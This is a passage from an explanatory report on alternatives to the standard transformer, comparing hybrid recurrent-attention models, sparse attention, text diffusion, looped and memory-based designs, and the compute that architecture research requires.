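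Merrill and colleagues also prove that a model with both recurrent and attention layers can solve a problem that neither kind of layer can solve alone. In this problem, a program swaps pointers to places in a long list, then reads the entry at one of them. The recurrent layers track the swaps, and the attention layers look up the entry. In experiments, the mixed model remained essentially perfect as the task grew, while the models with only one kind of layer got worse.

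### How much attention to keep

Most labs that adopted recurrent layers have kept some attention, usually in one layer out of four. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds that this is the median share among seven hybrid models, including K3. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano uses less, with attention in 15% of its layers and Mamba-2 in the rest.

The exact share of attention layers doesn't seem to matter much. Merrill and colleagues trained models of about a billion parameters with different shares and measured their loss on maths, code and general questions, in bits per byte of text. When the other layers used Gated DeltaNet, the loss was 0.674 with attention in half of the layers, 0.669 with a quarter and 0.675 with an eighth, compared with 0.682 for the transformer.

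The choice of recurrent layer mattered more. A hybrid with Mamba-2 and one attention layer in four scored 0.698, worse than the transformer, though it did better at most smaller sizes. The models' parameter counts differed somewhat, so small gaps in score mean little. But Mamba-2 can only fade its state, and this result suggests that being able to correct individual items in the state is useful.

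### Attention that reads less of the text

Labs can also keep attention but apply it to only a small part of the text. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a small network called an indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and the main attention then uses only the tokens with the highest scores. The indexer still compares every token with every earlier one, so its work grows with n², but each comparison takes much less compute than one in the main attention.

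Alibaba's Qwen team developed a variant for its model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the indexer scores blocks of four tokens, which cuts its work by a factor of four, and selects up to 512 blocks. The main attention therefore uses about 0.2% of the tokens in a million-token text. At that length, the attention layers processed the prompt 7.6 times faster than full attention and generated new text 4.9 times faster.

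Quality didn't suffer, with the average over eight general tests rising from 75.9 to 76.8. On MRCR, which tests whether the model can find the right one among several similar passages, the score at a million tokens rose from 20.7 to 26.4. Both MRCR scores are low. Full attention keeps the whole text in its cache, which makes exact recall possible but doesn't ensure that the model finds the right passage.

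Sparse attention leaves the cache at its full size, because any token might be useful later. It therefore combines well with latent attention, which shrinks the cache, and with recurrent layers, which don't need one. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, in three out of four layers and sparse attention in the fourth. The team added sparse attention near the end of pre-training and trained the model for about 200 billion more tokens, so a lab can convert an existing model without starting again.

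### Tests at equal compute

Merrill and colleagues ran the best large comparison with published details. They started from Olmo 3, Ai2's 7-billion-parameter transformer, which uses full attention in a quarter of its layers and sliding-window attention, limited to the last 4,096 tokens, in the rest. They replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, kept the parameter count and training speed about the same, and trained the new model on up to 6 trillion tokens.

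Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens and matched its score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, with 49% fewer. Olmo 3 needed 1.5 and 2 times as much training compute, respectively, to reach the same results. The hybrid was worse at code after the main stage of pre-training (17.1 against 19.6) but slightly better after the next stage. When both models were extended to long texts with the same method, the hybrid scored lower than Olmo 3 on RULER, a test of retrieval from long texts, at 4,000 tokens (92.8 against 95.8) but higher at 64,000 (76.9 against 70.9).

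Olmo 3 already used sliding windows, so this comparison doesn't show how a hybrid performs against full attention in every layer. The Qwen team tested this by training three mixture-of-experts models with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token, on 480 billion tokens. The full-attention model had the lowest average score on nine benchmarks, 49.9, although it needed the most computing resources on long texts. A hybrid with sliding windows of 128 tokens averaged 51.2, and one with Gated DeltaNet averaged 53.8.

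The team gives one score per benchmark for each design, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is chance. On one coding test, full attention beat the Gated DeltaNet hybrid. Moonshot AI and the Qwen team also have an interest in showing that their own designs work. But *Kimi Linear* (Kimi Team, 2025) reported that a KDA hybrid beat full attention on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning. Siems and colleagues, mostly at universities, also found that KDA models had lower loss than a transformer at every scale they tried. Four groups got similar results, so the advantage is probably real.

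### A constant gain or a steeper curve?

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, so a successor of equal importance should have a larger exponent in the scaling law. Merrill and colleagues tested for this. They trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and hybrids at seven sizes from 60 million to a billion parameters, measured each at five amounts of training text, and fitted the earlier scaling law for parameters (N) and tokens (D), with a floor E added:

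loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

α was 0.252 for the transformer and 0.226 for the hybrid, while β was 0.213 and 0.219. These differences are within the margin of error. If a lab splits its compute optimally between N and D, the exponent for compute is k = αβ/(α + β), which is 0.115 for the transformer and 0.111 for the hybrid. The hybrid's curve is therefore no steeper, and may be slightly flatter.

The clear difference was in B. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. If the other terms are equal, the hybrid needs

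(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

times fewer tokens for the same loss, at any scale. This is close to the savings in the 7-billion-parameter run.

Merrill and colleagues also project that the hybrid's token savings grow with model size, from a factor of 1.3 at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 at 70 billion, and that its compute savings grow as the target loss falls. With the exponents above, compute savings can keep growing only if the hybrid's loss floor, E, is lower than the transformer's, and the estimates of E are too uncertain to show that it is. At 10²² FLOP, the hybrid's predicted loss is 0.042 lower than the transformer's, but the 95% interval runs from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

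Other studies of language and images also suggest a constant gain. Siems and colleagues saw no sign that the transformer would catch up at larger scale, although KDA's lead seemed to narrow slightly in small models trained on a lot of text for their size. *On The Application of Linear Attention in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that linear attention follows a similar power law to ordinary attention in models that combine images and text.

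Recommendation systems are an exception. *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that a form of attention limited to part of a user's history raised the exponent for training compute 1.39-fold. This may be because these systems improve by using longer histories, and limiting attention saves more compute as the histories grow. The same could happen with language models if most of their training came to use very long texts, but existing scaling studies don't test this.

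Nobody has a good explanation for the hybrids' advantage. Merrill and colleagues suggest that a model that can express more kinds of computation learns more of the small tasks hidden in ordinary text. In their theory, this lowers the loss without changing the exponents, which matches their results. But at a billion parameters, hybrids with the narrower range of β, which can't do the swaps, scored slightly better than those that can, at 0.667 bits per byte against 0.669. Siems and colleagues extended KDA so that one update can also rotate items among several places. The extended version tracked rearrangements of three and four objects much better than ordinary KDA, but averaged 54.06% on the general tests, against 54.09%.

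### Attention is only part of the gain

Moonshot AI says K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, Kimi K2. That figure includes the gains from KDA, a sparser mixture of experts, better data, better training recipes and a change called Attention Residuals. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers receive. With Attention Residuals, each layer uses attention to select which earlier layers' outputs to draw on. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot AI attributes about 25% higher training efficiency to this change alone. If the gains multiply, the other changes together account for a factor of two, and KDA accounts for only part of that.

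Much of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's progress also came from other parts of the network. With about a ninth of the training compute, it beat its 397-billion-parameter predecessor on eight of fourteen benchmarks and came within 2.6 points on the other six. Both models use Gated DeltaNet in three quarters of their layers, so the switch away from full attention can't explain the ninefold reduction in training compute. In one test, the team widened the running total passed between layers to four parallel copies and added a gate that controls what each layer takes from them. This raised the average over nine benchmarks from 50.9 to 54.7, about as much as replacing most of the attention with Gated DeltaNet did.

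### What leading models use

Labs adopted these designs quickly. The newsletter Interconnects notes that by mid-2026, less than two years after Gated DeltaNet appeared, its descendants were in frontier models. Qwen3.5 and its successors use Gated DeltaNet. Siems and colleagues list Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI among the companies that have adopted KDA after Moonshot AI. Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that switching to linear attention in a hybrid design extended the model's usable context from 128,000 tokens to a million.

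Other strong models have kept attention in every layer. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes Z.ai's earlier GLM-5, which combines DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention, and MiniMax M2.5, which uses ordinary full attention with shared keys and values. MiniMax returned to full attention after trying a large-scale hybrid, MiniMax-01. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters that uses latent attention throughout. As recently as November 2026, *K2-Horizon* (2026) introduced a family of models with up to 375 billion parameters that keeps the established transformer design, also with shared keys and values.

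We should expect this variety if a hybrid saves at most a factor of two. A lab can lose that much through less mature software or a mistake in its training recipe, and a company whose users mainly send short prompts gains little from a smaller cache.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how many of their models' layers use attention, so nobody outside these companies can tell whether the best model is a hybrid. The response times mentioned earlier suggest that Claude 5 may handle long texts with less computation than full attention would need, but a hybrid, sparse attention or sliding windows could all produce that pattern.

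K3 and the Qwen models are better described as efficient transformers than as a new architecture. A Gated DeltaNet layer takes the same queries, keys and values as attention and fits in the same place in the network, so Merrill and colleagues could swap it into Olmo 3 with few other changes. The feed-forward layers, the experts and next-token training all remain. K3 also adds attention in a new place, between layers.

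The strongest argument for recurrent layers is that they can follow long series of changes that a transformer of fixed depth can't, though so far this advantage has been clear only in artificial tests. A model without attention would be a new architecture by almost any definition. At a billion parameters, pure Gated DeltaNet, which has no attention, has a slightly lower loss than the transformer (0.677 against 0.682 bits per byte), but it still can't reliably look up one entry in a list of 128.

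## Are there working alternatives to the whole transformer recipe?

Replacing attention leaves most of the transformer recipe in place. Other researchers want to change what a model learns to predict, how it learns or how it reasons, and some of their systems already work. Google has released a language model that writes 256 tokens at a time, and a very small network has solved some visual puzzles for less than a cent each. But none of these systems has matched the best transformers on general language tasks, and nobody has published results for most of them at a similar size.

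### Text diffusion

An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it adds one token at a time and can't change earlier ones. A text diffusion model starts from random tokens or blanks and revises many tokens at once over several rounds. It learns to do this by predicting the original tokens in passages where some have been replaced with random ones (uniform diffusion) or blanks (masked diffusion).

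*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google retrained Gemma 4, a mixture-of-experts transformer with 25.2 billion parameters, for diffusion, using less than a tenth as many tokens as the original training. DiffusionGemma fills a block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes, stores the finished block in the KV cache and starts the next.

Diffusion is very fast for a single user because it uses arithmetic units on the chip that would otherwise be mostly idle. A pass over 256 tokens takes only 3.2 times as long as a pass over one. On one H100, DiffusionGemma generated 1,479 tokens per second, while Gemma 4 generated 303 even with multi-token prediction. The advantage disappears at about 32 simultaneous users, because diffusion needs more arithmetic per token and the chip no longer has idle units to do it.

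The faster output is also lower in quality. On AIME 2026, a mathematics contest, DiffusionGemma scored 69.1% and Gemma 4 scored 88.3%. The same retrained weights scored 84.2% when generating one token at a time, so most of the loss came from generating tokens in parallel, though the model also reasons more briefly when it does so. The model can't base its choice of one token on the others it chooses in the same pass. If a sentence could end in "New York" or "Los Angeles", two separate choices might produce "New Angeles", which a later pass then has to repair.

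Being able to revise does sometimes help. Google's researchers turned off the thinking modes of Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, then asked each for the answer to a calculation before the working. Gemma 4 began with −1 and had to correct itself at the end. DiffusionGemma also began with −1, but changed it to the right answer, −25, as it generated the working. A reasoning model avoids this problem by doing the working first.

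The largest documented text diffusion model, described by Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) in *LLaDA2.0*, has 100 billion parameters. In Google's tests, its successor LLaDA 2.1 got 80% on AIME but only 45% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The result is so odd that the test settings probably didn't suit the model. The newest commercial model, Mercury 3 from the start-up Inception, writes over 1,000 tokens per second, according to Constantin (2026) in *Inception's Mercury 3*. Inception says the model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, but the benchmark results come only from the company.

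### How far behind is diffusion in training?

In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues (2026) compared diffusion and autoregressive language models at five compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP. Loss fell at about the same rate for both, but masked diffusion needed around 14 times as much compute as an autoregressive model to reach the same loss, and uniform diffusion needed 23 times as much. Some of the gap may come from measurement, because the exact loss of a diffusion model is usually too hard to calculate, so researchers use an upper bound.

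They also trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 2.1 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, uniform diffusion beat the autoregressive model on the GSM8K math test, by 65.8% to 62.9%. But every model in that test wrote one token at a time, so diffusion had no speed advantage. It also scored lower than the autoregressive model on all six tests of reading and common sense, one of them by 19 points.

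*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) is more optimistic. In models with 25 million to 570 million parameters, uniform diffusion improved fastest as compute grew, and the researchers suggest that it could eventually overtake autoregressive training. Whether it does depends on how much steeper its curve is. Suppose that uniform diffusion is 23 times behind at 10²⁰ FLOP and that its k in the scaling law is larger by a fraction r. If we ignore the loss floor, it catches up at

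10²⁰ × 23^(1/r) FLOP

If k is 25% larger, this is about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 probably used. If k is 10% larger, it is 4 × 10³³ FLOP, about a million times the largest training run extrapolated earlier for late 2026. Small studies can't measure k precisely enough to distinguish these cases. For this reason, *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) doesn't extend the diffusion curve beyond the measured runs.

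Labs can also add diffusion to an ordinary transformer. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) presents Uno, an autoregressive model with a small set of extra weights that uses diffusion to produce several tokens at once. It runs up to three times as fast as the original model with no loss of quality. A version with 8 billion parameters beat DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on every test of tool use, coding and long texts in the paper. So far, diffusion looks more useful for making a trained model generate text faster than for training a better one.

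### Reasoning in loops

A reasoning model has to write out each step before it can begin the next. A looped model instead passes its hidden state, the vectors inside the network, through the same layers several times before it outputs any text. This adds computation without adding parameters or lengthening the text.

The largest published language models of this kind have about 3 billion parameters. One of them, Ouro (2025), has 2.6 billion and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. It matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters on many tests. However, it runs each token through its layers four times, so it does about as much arithmetic as a 10-billion-parameter model, and the main saving is in memory.

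Much smaller looped networks became famous for solving puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM, 2025) has 27 million parameters, split between a fast-updating module and a slow-updating one. It scored 32% on puzzles that its developers had not seen. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and a simpler loop, and its developer reported 45% on the public puzzles. The TRM paper won the 2025 paper award from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test.

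*BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the unusual procedure on which these scores depend. HRM and TRM train on the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles. This is fair because every solver sees the examples and the final answers stay hidden. The software makes many altered copies of each puzzle and gives each copy its own learned label. The network then solves the copies, and a vote among its answers determines the final one. Each new puzzle therefore requires more training, which brings the cost to $1.48 per puzzle for HRM and $1.76 for TRM.

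The foundation also investigated which parts of HRM were responsible for its score. The score fell by only about five percentage points when an ordinary transformer of similar size replaced the brain-inspired, two-speed hierarchy that gave HRM its name. Revising the answer repeatedly mattered much more, as did training on altered copies of the evaluation puzzles. Training on other puzzles added relatively little.

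Engdahl and colleagues note that HRM-Text, a later version with a billion parameters, handles language and did well on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. The blog post *The Post-Transformer Era* describes another model that can vary its computing time, the continuous thought machine. It represents information by how the activity of pairs of neurons synchronises, and it can run for longer on harder inputs.

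### Dragon Hatchling

Dragon Hatchling, a 2025 design from the start-up Pathway, combines loops with a running memory. It uses a form of linear attention with very large vectors in which only a few numbers are active at a time. In the original tests, it performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers of the same size, from 10 million to a billion parameters. Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, says in *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026) that putting thoughts into words is not the best way to reason.

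BDH-CQ, the 2026 successor, has 150 million parameters. It reads a puzzle's examples in turn and updates a memory S after each one. It then works on the question by repeatedly updating a separate workspace H:

Sₜ = U(Sₜ₋₁, exampleₜ)

Hᵣ₊₁ = F(Hᵣ, S)

Its weights stay fixed throughout, so it can attempt a new puzzle without the extra training that HRM needs. Given two attempts per puzzle, it solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5%. More loops helped, and the score was only 21% at the lowest effort setting.

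Pathway (2026) advertises BDH-CQ as about 11 times cheaper per puzzle than GPT-5.6 Luna on its low reasoning setting, which scores 34.2%. Pathway calculates its cost of $0.0007 per puzzle from 0.85 seconds on a chip that rents for $3 an hour, while Luna costs about $0.008 after a price cut. But Engdahl and colleagues also report a cost of $0.00265 for their standard setting, with the same 118 puzzles solved, which would make BDH-CQ only three times cheaper. The comparison also sets Pathway's hardware cost against the price OpenAI charges customers, and a system trained on ARC-style puzzles against a general-purpose model.

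The 29.5% score is fairly solid. Two of the paper's co-authors, from outside Pathway, carried out what the paper calls an independent audit. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that Łukasz Kaiser, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, says he has replicated the result. But Pathway keeps the exact update rules and the full training recipe secret, so outsiders can't find out what makes the system work by removing parts one at a time, as the foundation did with HRM.

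In Engdahl and colleagues' own experiments, BDH-CQ generalised unevenly to larger problems. Given examples of sorting two to four bars by height, it sorted five almost perfectly, but it succeeded in 29 of 36 cases with six bars and in only 1 of 24 with eight. However, it copied patterns and extended lines successfully at every size they tried.

There is much less evidence on language. In CodeSOTA's *Dragon Hatchling, trained in Polish* (2026), an outsider trained a version with 25.3 million parameters and called it a working baseline, not a frontier model. Engdahl and colleagues assert in one sentence that early experiments with 1 billion to 600 billion parameters confirm "Transformer-like scaling laws", but Live Science describes 600 billion as a size Pathway plans to reach. Even if the claim is right, scaling like a transformer would not make Dragon Hatchling's advantage grow with compute.

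### Mobius: one memory for every layer

Each layer of a transformer has its own feed-forward network, which researchers commonly regard as a store of knowledge. To use something stored in an early layer after reaching a late one, the model has to write a token and start another pass. *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a design in which all layers share one large store. The laboratory trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch and found that it matched an ordinary transformer's score on MMLU with 62.6% of the data. This 1.6-fold reduction in data is about the same as that from hybrids, but the reduction in compute may be smaller because each pass runs less efficiently.

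The more striking result is a nearly fourfold increase in speed. The team converted Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B to the new design, trained it on another trillion tokens, and then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The converted model was slightly more accurate than Qwen3.5 on average, and it was faster mainly because it wrote shorter chains of reasoning. On one algebra question, it used 516 tokens, while Qwen3.5 used 2,364, almost half of them to repeat and check its work.

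The speed-up may not come from the architecture. The comparison uses the original Qwen3.5-35B rather than a copy given the same extra training, and fine-tuning or reinforcement learning can shorten a model's reasoning without changing its architecture. The extra training clearly had large effects elsewhere. The score on one biology test rose from 3.77 to 51.40, which new training data can explain much more easily than a shared memory can. The team has not established why the reasoning became shorter.

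*Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* (机器之心, 2026) suggests that a shared store could also help a model combine facts it learned separately. It reports a twofold improvement on some such tasks, but the test used a toy model. Mobius still uses self-attention, so it is better described as a modified transformer than as a successor.

### Learning while in use

An ordinary model's weights stop changing when its training ends. The model can use whatever is in its prompt, but it keeps nothing once the conversation is over. Google's Titans design adds a small memory network, M, whose weights continue to change as the model reads. For each token, M tries to predict a value v from a key k, and the model measures the error:

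loss = ½ ‖v − M(k)‖²

It then adjusts M's weights slightly to reduce this loss, as in ordinary training. A surprising token produces a larger error, so it changes the memory more. A forgetting term gradually removes old information.

If M is a single grid of numbers, one step of this procedure is the delta rule from the previous section, so Kimi K3 already learns during use in this limited sense. Titans replaces the grid with a network of several layers and also carries some of the surprise over from one token to the next.

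Nested learning, a follow-up from Google, uses several memories that update at different speeds. The fast ones adapt to the current text and the slow ones keep information that should last, which could let a model learn new things without overwriting old ones. Google tested the idea in Hope, a model with about 1.3 billion parameters. *The Post-Transformer Era* points out that nobody has yet worked out how such a model should decide what to keep in long-term memory.

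The published tests of Titans mostly measure language modelling and recall from long texts, some over 2 million tokens. A model that remembers a long document has not necessarily learned from experience. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an independent reimplementation, found that models with the memory did better than models with attention alone, but that Titans did not always beat established models.

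### Predicting a summary of the world

LeCun's plan to predict an abstract summary of a scene uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns the visible part of an image or video, x, into vectors. A predictor then estimates the vectors that a second encoder produces for the hidden part, y:

loss = ‖P(E₁(x)) − E₂(y)‖

The encoders can leave out unpredictable details, but they could also bring the loss to zero without learning anything useful, by giving every image the same vector. A common remedy is to set the second encoder's weights to a slowly changing average of the first's, instead of training them directly on the loss.

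V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, has about 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on over a million hours of video. After further training on 62 hours of robot recordings, it controlled robot arms in laboratories that were not in its training data, and succeeded 65% to 80% of the time at picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with four minutes for a system that predicted video frames.

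This is good evidence that a robot can plan without predicting every pixel. But the tasks were short and simple, and the researchers had to show the system an image of the goal. Also, no JEPA language model competes with leading transformers. V-JEPA 2 supports LeCun's case for a new training objective but not the case for a new architecture, because its encoder is a transformer.

### Neural operators

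Neural operators learn how whole physical fields change, such as the temperature at every point in a room. In the most common kind, each layer does the following to a field u:

new u = σ(W·u + F⁻¹(R·F(u)))

F splits the field into waves of different lengths, R multiplies the longer waves by learned weights, and F⁻¹ recombines them. W adjusts each point separately, and σ is a simple non-linear step. Every point can therefore influence every other point in about n log n operations, compared with about n² for attention. The learned weights apply to waves rather than to particular points, so the same network can work on a finer grid than the one it was trained on.

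The best-known result is FourCastNet (2022), a weather model that produces a week-long global forecast in less than two seconds. For short-range forecasts of large-scale conditions, it matched the accuracy of the leading European model, which solves the equations of physics directly. FourCastNet kept the overall structure of a transformer but replaced attention with the neural operator.

Anima Anandkumar, who helped develop neural operators, has co-founded Accelerated Understanding to sell such models for chip design and other industrial uses. According to 凤凰网科技's *拒绝贝索斯重金邀约后，他们做出一款绕开Transformer的新AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the company says its model can take in 5 trillion units of data in one prompt, which would be about 5 million times as many as the flagship models from Anthropic and Google can handle. There is no public test of this claim.

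The comparison also isn't very meaningful. A cube with 17,100 points along each side contains 5 trillion points, but neighbouring points in a physical field usually have almost the same value, so each carries far less information than a word. The model is meant to predict physical processes, and it may do that very well without being an alternative to language models.

Even within physics, many reported advantages are unreliable. In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed 76 papers that claimed machine learning beat standard methods for solving equations about fluids, and found that 60 had compared it with a weak version of the standard method.

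### What would be convincing?

Most of these systems are either small by current standards or still based on transformers:

| Approach | Largest documented model | Still uses transformer layers? |
|---|---|---|
| Text diffusion | 100 billion parameters | Usually |
| Mobius | 35 billion | Yes |
| Looped language models | About 3 billion | Yes |
| Titans and nested learning | About 1.3 billion | In some versions |
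| JEPA | About 1.2 billion, on video | Usually |
| Dragon Hatchling | 1 billion | No |

Core Automation can't go in the table because it has no publicly known model or research results to check. 机器之心 reports that Core Automation's founder Jerry Tworek and Rohan Anil, the former head of pre-training for Google's Gemini, regard the transformer as the biggest bottleneck on the way to AGI.

Supporters of the alternatives can fairly reply that the transformer also started small, as a 2017 translation system from which few people could have predicted ChatGPT. Companies have since spent years and huge sums improving transformers, and no rival has had similar investment. DiffusionGemma, for example, inherited its design and data from a model built for another purpose, which may have held it back.

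Still, the transformer had stronger evidence behind it at that stage. It translated better than the best existing systems, with a small fraction of their training compute. None of the alternatives has done the same in language. BDH-CQ is the closest parallel because its cost per puzzle is very low, but it scored below a cheap general-purpose model.

A lack of money also doesn't fully explain the missing evidence. In Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew fourfold while compute (C) grew thirtyfold. An equally important successor should show a similar pattern long before it reaches frontier scale. If its advantage grew in proportion to C^0.4, as the transformer's roughly did, a tenfold saving at 10¹⁸ FLOP would become a 400-fold saving at 10²². With growth proportional to C^0.1, the saving would reach only 25-fold, and part of that increase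 could come from better tuning at the larger sizes.

A convincing study would compare a new design with a modern, well-tuned transformer over several orders of magnitude of compute, giving both the same data and the same effort. It would also need a score that is fair to both, which is difficult for models that don't predict the next token. If the new design improved faster with compute across the whole range, and a second lab found the same thing, other labs would have a strong reason to try it at full scale.

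A new architecture could instead show an ability that transformers of every tested size lack, even when they can reason at length and use tools. Solving ARC-AGI-1 puzzles wouldn't show this, because transformers already solve many of them. Tracking a long series of swaps in a single pass wouldn't either, because a reasoning model can write down each step. Learning on the job would be a better test. A model could spend several weeks on unfamiliar work, then lose access to its notes and past conversations. To pass, it would have to still do the work well and keep its older skills. The transformer it is compared with should also be fine-tuned regularly on the same experience. Otherwise, the test would show only that changing a model's weights helps it learn.

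## Does finding a new architecture itself take large amounts of compute?

Comparing architectures across several orders of magnitude of scale takes a lot of chips. If researchers can't recognise a better architecture without such a comparison, hardware and ideas aren't really rival sources of progress, because a lab with more hardware can also test more ideas.

Small tests take little compute, but they can mislead. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Suppose a new design is twice as efficient as the transformer at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but its k in the scaling law is 9% smaller. Its efficiency relative to the transformer then falls in proportion to C^(−0.1), and by 10²⁵ FLOP it is only half as efficient. The scaling tests behind Olmo Hybrid, on models of up to a billion parameters, could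 not have ruled out a difference in k that small.

Small tests can also miss good ideas. Epoch AI notes that training for reasoning would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model the size of GPT-2, but it became very important for models the size of GPT-4. Someone could have had the idea much earlier and reasonably dropped it.

### What labs spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, trial runs and unreleased models.

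This figure seems to conflict with a report by The Information, cited in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute that year. Both figures could be right if "training" in the report includes trial runs and unreleased models, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Research and development includes final training runs, so these figures are weaker evidence about spending on experiments than the OpenAI estimate.

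### What past inventions needed

These budgets don't measure how much compute a good idea requires, since a rich lab may run experiments it could do without. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked at 36 pre-training improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

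| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| AdamW | Adjusts parameters during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer | Replaces recurrence with attention | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | Keeps a layer's numbers in a steady range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less data movement | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
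| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible |

These amounts are tiny. At its top 16-bit speed, one H100 could repeat every experiment in the 2017 transformer paper in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, often because they produce the same result more efficiently, so nobody has to train a model to check them. Some of these still need many chips for a short time. ZeRO, for example, used hardware with the combined speed of about 50 H100s.

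Barnett then estimated that about half of the innovations would still have been possible if nobody could use more than the training compute of GPT-2, or more than eight H100s. The true share might be higher, since researchers under a limit would waste less compute.

The requirements are rising, though. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the total required grew about 2.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar grew only 1.3-fold. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. That is still 10 to 100 times less than the largest training runs of 2025, but more than most universities can afford.

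Barnett's count leaves out experiments that failed. If 99 ideas had failed for every one as good as the transformer, and each had taken as much compute, the whole search would have taken 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about an eightieth of the compute used to train GPT-3. Failures alone therefore don't make the search compute-intensive.

The later large-scale tests, which Barnett also mostly leaves out, make a bigger difference. Training Olmo Hybrid's 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the 6ND rule, over 6,000 times as much as all the experiments in the transformer paper. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about a week to do this. A test with 1% of the compute of the largest training run extrapolated earlier for late 2026 would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice as much as training GPT-4.

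How much testing a design needs also depends on how good it is. A hybrid saves at most about a factor of two, and distinguishing that from a lucky choice of settings takes careful work at large scale. A successor as important as the transformer should stand out in much smaller runs. A small group could therefore find one and have good reason to think it was special, but showing that the advantage lasts at the frontier would take a rich lab.

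### Can researchers replace experiments?

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, L is research effort, K is experiment compute, and a is the weight on effort. The number r determines how easily compute and effort can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − r), is the percentage change in the ratio of compute to effort when their relative price changes by 1%.

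Suppose a is 0.5 and a lab gets ten times the researchers with the same compute. If substitution is easy, with r = 0.5 and σ = 2,

Y = [0.5 × √10 + 0.5]² ≈ 4.3

so research goes more than four times as fast. If researchers and compute are needed in nearly fixed proportions, with r = −9 and σ = 0.1,

Y = [0.5 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.5]^(−1/9) ≈ 1.08

and the lab gains only 8%. The difference is even greater with a thousand times the researchers:

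| Elasticity σ | Output with 10× the researchers | Output with 1,000× |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 266× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 0.1 | 1.08× | 1.08× |

When σ is above 1, good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones. When σ is below 1, adding researchers can't raise output past a certain ceiling, because untested ideas pile up.

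### One history, two answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each lab chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do, and measured how the mix changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate of σ was 2.58, which would make researchers and compute easy substitutes.

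In the second version, they counted experiments close to the size of the lab's largest models instead of raw compute, and estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that the inputs have to be used in fixed proportions.

An invented example shows how one history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and labs respond by using 380 times as much of it per researcher. The ratio has changed far more than the price, and σ is

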